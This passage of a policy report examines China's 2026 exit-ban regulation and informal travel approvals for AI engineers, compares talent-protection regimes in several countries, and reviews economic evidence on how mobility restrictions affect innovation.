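An engineer who is refused permission stays in China, and the company keeps her passport. There are no reports of written reasons or appeals. No report identifies an engineer who was refused permission for an ordinary trip, and it is unclear from the reports whether people who travel without permission lose their jobs. According to several accounts, the Chinese authorities barred at least one founder of Manus from leaving in spring 2026, but this was during an inquiry into the company's sale.

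Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain how a similar system works for public officials. In their analysis of the new exit and entry rules, they distinguish between an employer's internal approval and a formal exit ban. An official who travels without the employer's approval has generally broken an internal rule, but border officers stop someone only when a competent authority has imposed a ban and told the immigration service about it. An employer's permission also does not protect a traveller from a ban by another authority.

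If private companies' rules work in the same way, a researcher who still had her passport might be able to board a plane and face the consequences later. Holding her passport prevents this without anyone having to issue a ban. If she falsely reported it lost to get a replacement, she would risk detention and then a formal exit ban for fraudulently obtaining travel documents.

### The exit and entry rules of 2026

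The State Council approved the new regulation on 29 June 2026 and Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of its 19 articles cover subjects unrelated to AI, such as warnings about dangerous destinations and the agencies that help people with visas.

Article 4 contains the exit bans. In the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

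- The person has served administrative detention for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud. The ban lasts between six months and three years from the end of the punishment.
- The person has done something illegal abroad that endangers national security and interests. The ban lasts between six months and three years from their return to China.
- The person has violated rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit.

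An AI engineer who gave a state secret to a foreign official during a trip to Paris could fall under the second ground. A department of the State Council could then impose the ban, or the engineer's provincial government could impose it after a Chinese embassy or another body had verified the facts.

The third ground is more important for AI staff because it can apply to an engineer who has not left China. Sending restricted code to a colleague in Singapore might be enough. The Ministry of Commerce or another department of the State Council makes the decision. Article 4 does not require a prior conviction or regulatory fine, and the violation only has to be one that "may" endanger security.

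Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about what the article allows. Song and Guan argue that the third ground requires an actual violation, so officials may not ban someone from leaving China just because of their job or employer. The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC reads the rules more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on anyone who may threaten national security, even if they haven't breached export law. The wording of the third ground supports Song and Guan. But the phrase "or other regulations" doesn't specify which rules count, and the ministry that imposes the ban also decides whether a violation has occurred.

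Under Article 6, the authority must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and how to challenge it. It can withhold all of this if disclosure could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the third ground concerns security by definition, officials may use that exception often, and an engineer might learn of the ban only at the airport.

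Article 3 could also affect AI staff. Travellers must give true reasons for their trip, and immigration officers can ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons. Officers can refuse exit to someone who lies. They could turn back an engineer who claimed to be going on holiday but had emails about a job interview in London, even without a ban under Article 4.

The regulation is quite different from the practice that Bloomberg described:

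| | Unpublished approval system | Technology ban under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Importance of the person's work | A violation that may endanger security |
| Who decides | Unnamed authorities, sometimes with the employer | Ministry of Commerce or another State Council department |
| Main means | Permission before each trip, with some passports held by employers | A formal ban that border officers enforce |
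| Written reasons | None reported | Required, unless a security or criminal exception applies |
| Families | Some need approval | No ground based on a relative's job |

China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already allowed exit bans, as Song and Guan point out. The new regulation gives officials a more specific ground for using them in technology cases, but it does not introduce a general system of exit approval. Article 4 gives companies no legal basis for keeping the passports of engineers who have done nothing wrong, or agencies for making engineers' spouses ask permission for a short trip abroad. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, was therefore only partly right when he said that the new rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis, as reported in Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners*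 (2026).

But the ban could make the unpublished system easier to enforce. Song and Guan warn that even a conversation or remote access to a computer might count as transferring controlled technology. Since October, a temporary rule has required exporters to register transfers of the AI technologies that China proposes to add to its export control list. A researcher who travels without approval and discusses her work could therefore give officials grounds for a formal ban when she returns.

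No case of officials using the technology ground against an AI engineer appears to have become public by early December 2026. The rules may also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign firms in China. The Thai news agency InfoQuest relayed a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo that they do. Taiwan warned its technology workers that they might be at risk on visits to the mainland, because Chinese law treats Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens.

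### Officials, nuclear scientists and state executives

Most Chinese people can travel abroad freely, but Reuters reports that China has for many years restricted private travel by senior officials and by state-company executives with access to confidential information. In 2023, Reuters found that civil servants and employees of state-linked companies faced tighter limits on private trips and closer checks on their foreign contacts. China has also restricted the movements of university researchers and nuclear scientists, according to 정 (2026), *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*.

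Employers of public officials already approved their private trips and kept their travel documents. The restrictions on AI staff extended this practice to private companies. Managers of state-owned companies generally count as public officials under Chinese law, so they accepted special duties when they chose their careers, whereas an engineer who joined a private start-up did not.

The state extended the practice to private firms because the experts work there. According to Bloomberg, as quoted by InternetUA, many of China's best AI specialists developed their skills after ChatGPT launched, mostly at large technology companies or private start-ups.

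Nuclear weapons scientists are also a poor model for AI researchers because governments expect them to work in secret and publish little about their most sensitive results. AI researchers publish many of their methods, and DeepSeek gives away its model weights, so stopping a researcher from visiting Vancouver protects only the company's remaining secrets and the experience that would make the researcher valuable to a rival.

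Taiwan's approval rule for trips to mainland China is narrower because it depends on government funding, and it appears in a published law. South Korean companies can ask for an expert's travel records, but only with the expert's consent.

### Why Beijing restricts travel

China does not appear to have explained the approval system publicly, so the reported reasons for it come mainly from the anonymous sources. According to the 2025 reports, officials feared that AI experts would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain an executive and use them as leverage in negotiations. The Wall Street Journal compared the second scenario to Canada's detention of an executive of the telecoms company Huawei at Washington's request. The Decoder reported that officials also worried about American companies acquiring valuable technology.

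A third concern is recruitment. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, links the restrictions on senior engineers to fears that Western companies are hiring away the best people. Travel controls probably work better against recruitment than against leaks, because an engineer can describe a training method in a video call but cannot easily take a job in San Francisco without leaving China.

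Meta's purchase of Manus increased officials' concern about losing technology and staff, according to Bloomberg. But Newtalk notes that no evidence shows the case directly caused the restrictions on AI staff and their families. Some of the restrictions began before the purchase.

The government has said much more about the published regulation. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) lists the regulation's aims as orderly administration, the protection of travellers' rights, and national sovereignty, security and development. An official statement quoted in Yang's *New rules to cut overseas travel risks* (2026) presented it as a response to new problems as China opens up further. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that, after worried discussion online, the internet regulator said the rules targeted people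 involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers.

ABC News also quotes the consultancy Trivium, which saw the regulation as another sign of how serious China is about stopping the transfer of important technology and know-how. The official and outside explanations are compatible. Most of the regulation deals with scams, visas and dangerous destinations, but it also has a clause on technology exports, which the government would not have needed if it cared only about those other issues.

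### The objection to vague rules

Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). He added that outsiders would learn how China applied the rules only after it had used them. He feared that officials could restrict a wide and "potentially arbitrary" range of people.

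His example was Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in June 2026. The US government called the detention wrongful, and China replied that Min Zin was suspected of breaking the law. The case shows how little outsiders may learn about a security accusation, but it is weak evidence about AI staff because Min Zin is a foreign citizen under arrest rather than a Chinese engineer waiting for permission to travel.

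Vague rules can help a government because people who don't know where the limit is tend to stay well away from it. Dylan Loh of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the regulation would "send a message" that China will act against leaks. One Beijing resident told the Globe and Mail that he felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September.

Companies are likely to be cautious too. Song and Guan advise them to include travel in their export control checks, keep written records and set clear limits on what staff may discuss abroad. They recommend particular care when a whole team moves or an employee joins a foreign competitor. This is sensible legal advice, but a cautious company may find it simpler to cancel a trip than to follow it.

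The objection to the unpublished system is stronger, because engineers can't challenge a rule they haven't been shown. The Next Web calls the holding of passports an informal exit ban without judicial review. Someone under a formal ban at least has a right to reasons and redress, unless officials use the exception. The government could publish the criteria, the deciding agency and a way to appeal without publishing a list of strategically important engineers, which it could argue would help foreign recruiters and spies.

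### Conferences, hiring and new companies

The restrictions almost certainly keep some Chinese researchers away from foreign conferences, but none of the reports gives a number. Measuring the effect would require comparing how many senior staff from Chinese companies attended in person before and after the restrictions spread. Counting research papers would not reveal it, since a researcher can still publish and present by video, or send a colleague who is not on the list. Foreign researchers can visit China instead, though those who give false information in a visa application can now be banned from entering for one to five years.

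The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. The figure does not measure the effect of China's controls, because it includes years before the first known restrictions on private AI staff in 2025 and does not show how much of the fall was in migration from China. American visa policy and better jobs in China could explain much of the change.

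Researchers are less likely to leave for a foreign rival if their employer holds their passports, at least in the short term. But the employer may also have more trouble recruiting people who studied abroad, have family there or want to travel. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, as Nusca reported. The strongest open Chinese models moved closer to the frontier on AISI's cyber tasks in the year after the first reports, so the evidence so far does not show a loss of strength. But those models depend on people the companies hired earlier, and the effects of weaker recruitment would take years to appear.

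Bloomberg argues that ambitious engineers may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. A 24-year-old graduate in Shanghai can probably still take a job in Singapore without attracting attention. After five years of important work at DeepSeek, the same person might need permission for a holiday. The restrictions therefore give young engineers who want an international career a reason to leave before they become valuable enough for the state to stop them.

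Founders face a similar choice, made harder by the rules on outbound investment. They can register a company abroad in a few days, but it won't be worth much to investors if its best engineers can't leave China to join it. Even if China published a record of refused travel requests, it would not show how many founders now leave earlier, because those who leave as students don't have to request permission.

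## Why the systems differ, and what they cost developers

Suppose a foreign company offers a job to an engineer who helped train her country's best AI model. She would take no files, but she would remember the methods. Her government's options depend on where she works.

| Where she works | Before she leaves | After she has left |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Advise her employer on checking and monitoring staff | Prosecute her if she passes on trade secrets for a foreign power |
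| Japan | Vet her, but only for access to the government's own secrets | Prosecute her for misusing trade secrets, whether or not a foreign state is involved |
| South Korea | Very little, because AI models do not appear to be on its core technology list | Prosecute her for leaking trade secrets abroad |
| Taiwan | Very little, for the same reason | Prosecute her for taking trade secrets for use abroad |
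| France | Vet her before she enters a restricted laboratory | Prosecute her if she spies for a foreign power; otherwise, her employer can sue |
| China | Make her ask permission to travel, while her employer may hold her passport | Prosecute her for giving trade secrets to foreigners, if she comes back |

The first five would generally need a criminal case to stop her at the airport. Chinese border officers can also enforce an exit ban that a ministry has imposed for breaking export rules. Only China appears able to stop her from leaving the country without accusing her of anything, through an approval system with unpublished rules.

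The answers change if she makes advanced chips instead of AI models. Taiwan could then prosecute her under its core technology offences, and a South Korean employer could offer her a contract that bars her from joining foreign competitors. A good explanation must therefore account for differences between industries within a country as well as differences between countries.

### The political system

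The political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *Party-state capitalism in China* that "state capitalism" no longer describes the Chinese economy well. They call the current system "party-state capitalism", in which the Communist Party puts its political survival before economic development. The state still owns companies and intervenes in markets, but officials also use the party's power to discipline private businesses and expect entrepreneurs to follow the party line.

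If that is right, private developers can be expected to face the same controls as state companies whenever officials see a political risk, even if the controls slow growth. The travel restrictions fit this pattern well, since China first used them on officials and state executives and then extended them to private engineers. The informal pressure on start-ups to refuse American money also fits it well.

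The theory that the party puts control above everything else explains open models less well. Such a party would be unlikely to let DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights that nobody can recall, yet the October 2026 draft would license most such releases automatically. One reply is that open models also serve the party by spreading Chinese influence abroad. But a theory that can explain both a ban and a release does little to help a developer predict which to expect.

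It also does little to explain why democracies differ from one another, or why some of them restrict movement. Taiwan can fine state-funded researchers who work on core technologies for travelling to mainland China without approval, and South Korea can block the sale of a private company.

*China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, by the same three scholars, offers a partial answer. Foreign governments came to see Chinese companies' closeness to the state as a threat and acted against them. Within three years, the European Commission went from calling those companies' activities in developed democracies a "reciprocal benefit" to treating them as a major security liability. Some of the controls in Europe and Taiwan may therefore be reactions to China's system, which makes it harder to treat each country as a separate test of the theory.

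### Who owns the developers

Another explanation is that states give companies orders when they can enforce them, and otherwise negotiate. Britain's leading AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet, an American company, so ministers sign memoranda with it. DeepSeek's founder controls the company and is subject to Chinese law, so Beijing can give it orders.

This explains AISI's trouble in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold their new models. It doesn't explain why Britain gives the same voluntary advice to companies it could easily regulate, such as a British-owned start-up with 40 employees. Japan's developers are mostly Japanese-owned, yet its clearance law doesn't cover most of their own secrets. In China, foreign ownership has not protected companies from the state. Alibaba has shareholders around the world, but some of its staff need approval to travel,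 and Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus after it was completed.

### The habits of older industries

Governments may simply protect AI with the tools they already have. *Scale Is Not a System*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, describes older research on "developmental states" by Chalmers Johnson, Alice Amsden and Robert Wade. According to the essay, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialised quickly with capable officials who chose industries to support, steered credit to them and pushed companies to export.

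One might expect officials who helped build an industry to list its technologies and seek some control over their sale, as South Korea and Taiwan do for chips. South Korea's export rules and Taiwan's travel rule are also stricter where public money paid for the research.

Japan was the model for this research, but it chose security clearances over a core technology law like its neighbours'. Its wish to match its Western allies probably explains that choice better than its industrial history does.

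A government's habits explain which tools it uses better than they explain when it uses them. For years, South Korea and Taiwan have had lists to which they could add language models, but they have not done so.

### Distance from the leading models

A state has more reason to guard a technology if its officials believe their country is ahead. A country that is behind usually gains more from exchanging people and ideas. South Korea and Taiwan lead in chips and trail in AI models, and they protect chips much more strictly.

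The timing of China's controls also fits this explanation. The first reported warnings to AI staff came a month after DeepSeek released R1, and the draft export controls followed a year in which Chinese models moved closer to the frontier. It also helps explain why Chinese developers release open weights, since a developer a few months behind has less to lose by giving its model away.

Britain doesn't fit this pattern well. It has one of the world's leading laboratories, Google DeepMind, yet the government still relies on advice and agreements. DeepMind's American ownership may partly explain this, but it doesn't explain why the government also takes a light approach to British start-ups.

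There are too few countries to separate these explanations statistically. Distance from the technological frontier seems to be the best guide to which technologies a state protects, and habit the best guide to the tools it chooses. The political system matters most for how far officials can go without publishing a rule. The argument from distance would look much weaker if a South Korean developer took the lead in AI and Seoul still left models off its list of protected technologies. The argument from party control would look stronger if Chinese models fell far behind and Beijing kept restricting engineers' travel.

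### What limits on job changes do to invention

Most evidence on the drawbacks of restricting staff comes from the United States. At different times, some states have changed their laws on moving between employers, so economists can compare invention in those states with invention elsewhere.

Many American companies use non-compete agreements, contracts that stop staff from joining or starting a rival. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, measured how easily companies could enforce them in every state from 1991 to 2014. They also counted each state's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. After a legal change of average size that made the agreements easier to enforce, a state's weighted count fell by 16 to 18 per cent, and the effect lasted at least ten years.

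Companies might have been keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, so the economists checked medicines and medical devices. Companies patent almost everything in those fields because rivals can copy a product by taking it apart, but patenting fell there too.

When the law made non-competes easier to enforce, public companies spent more on intangible assets, which include research, but produced fewer patents. Supporters of non-competes were therefore right that companies would invest more if their staff couldn't take the results to a rival. But inventors changed jobs less often, and people started fewer businesses. The fall in patents was twice as large for those that drew on other American companies' work, which suggests that ideas were spreading more slowly.

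A separate study is closer to the engineer's case because it concerns people who take only their memories. Some American courts can temporarily stop an employee from joining a rival if they would inevitably reveal secrets in the new job, even if they never signed a non-compete. In the best-known case, a court kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, followed 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003 and compared those in states that adopted this doctrine with inventors elsewhere. Inventors under the doctrine produced less, measured by patents and citations, although some of the fall came from companies choosing secrecy over patents.

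The two teams disagree about the cause. Johnson and colleagues blame the slower spread of ideas. Contigiani and colleagues found no support for that explanation. They think inventors made less effort because they could no longer use good work to attract outside offers.

On either account, China may lose less from its travel restrictions than the American figures suggest. The reports describe limits on going abroad but none on changing employers at home. An engineer at DeepSeek can presumably still take an offer from Moonshot and bring her ideas with her. A chip engineer in Taiwan has far fewer domestic employers, so a ban on working for foreign companies would rule out a much larger share of her job options.

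Other evidence is mixed. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, found that enforceable non-competes did even more damage to the most novel patents, which is worrying for developers trying to invent new methods. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that workers earned less where non-competes were easier to enforce, and that enforceability also affected workers across state borders. However, Contigiani and colleagues cite the economist Ivan Png's finding that larger companies in technology-intensive fields spent more on research after their states adopted a uniform trade secrets law.

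During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, then lifted the orders together when the war ended. Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, and fewer inventions built on the secret ones. Japan's patent secrecy scheme could have similar effects if officials used it widely, though it offers inventors compensation.

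None of this research measures AI developers directly. Developers often publish their methods or keep them secret without seeking a patent, so patent counts would miss much of what they gain or lose. The American results make it likely that restrictions harm developers, but they don't show how large the harm would be for a developer in Seoul or Hangzhou.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The best data on AI researchers come from studies of who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, traced the education and employers of authors from 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from December 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

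| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Of these, the share who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned | 12% | Not reported | 28% |

Travel restrictions can't explain most of this change. The share who stayed had reached 58 per cent in 2022, more than two years before the first reports of pressure on private AI staff. Researchers who had moved back told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours. Visa problems and American suspicion of Chinese students also discouraged people from going to the United States or staying there.

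The figures may exaggerate China's position. Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in laboratories that publish little.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. So China now keeps more of its new graduates, but most of the experienced researchers who had already settled in America have stayed there.

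Studies of DeepSeek show how far a developer can get with people trained in its own country. Johnston and Zegart's 2025 paper, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, covers the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five main papers. Only 24 per cent had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, covers seven papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

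The update also reports that 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Everyone in the sample had written a paper with DeepSeek, so most of them were bound to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure is a better guide to how many researchers America loses, because they began with people who were working in America.

Countries without exit controls do not seem to be suffering large net losses of AI talent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks the net movement of leading AI authors and inventors, using data that exclude China. In 2025 Britain had a slight net gain, France and Japan were almost level, and South Korea had a small net loss. The United States still had a net gain, but the report's index fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Visa rules and a weaker job market could both have contributed to the fall. A net figure near zero can also hide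 large movements in both directions, including the loss of a few very important people.

### Whether other countries should copy China

The debate in the democracies is about restrictions milder than holding engineers' passports, which hardly anyone proposes. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen, a doctoral student at Oxford, calls controls as strict as China's unthinkable in the West. He would rather use better funding and an open research culture to keep researchers. But he also thinks governments that pay to train important researchers could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a cooling-off period before a new job, repayment of costs or reports on later employment.

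The best evidence for tighter restrictions is that a few departures can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then co-founded Moonshot. The 80 DeepSeek authors with American experience are the most cited group in the Hoover study, and most of them now work in China. On average, 87 out of 100 people stay, but that figure doesn't measure the damage that one of the others could do.

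But it is hard to see which rule would have kept Yang in America. Officials would have had to pick him out years before Moonshot existed and stop him from leaving even though he had done nothing wrong. Yen proposes letting institutions consider "flight risk" when they hire and train people, without discriminating by nationality. In practice, a manager guessing who might move to China would find it hard to ignore where someone's parents live.

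That kind of suspicion can drive people away. Yen gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for a well-funded institute in Beijing in 2020, after his ideas had become marginal in America and his background had led to distrust. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 per cent of researchers at American universities who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them.

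Supporters of openness can also point out that America kept most of the 100 researchers without any power to stop them from leaving, and that China's retention improved before its travel restrictions began. Restrictions might not slow Chinese developers much. In written testimony to a US House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan argued that distillation does not fully explain their progress, because they have published real innovations of their own.

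Some knowledge spreads only when people move. Li, a researcher at Singapore's RSIS quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), expects restrictions on both sides to stop this "tacit layer" from moving. Li thinks elite researchers may still find ways to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. China's approval system could reverse that pattern, because it targets senior staff.

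Copying China's policy would probably harm Britain or America more than it harms China. DeepSeek recruits mostly from Chinese universities, so it loses little if foreigners are afraid to join. About 35 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China, and London's laboratories also recruit worldwide. Many of those people would hesitate to take a job they might not be allowed to leave.

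Yen's cooling-off period is easier to defend if it is short, paid and limited to the few people who know a developer's unpublished methods. It would still be a kind of non-compete, with the harms economists have measured. But rivals sometimes rediscover an AI method within weeks, so after a few months much of what the engineer remembers would have lost its value, and she could still take the job.
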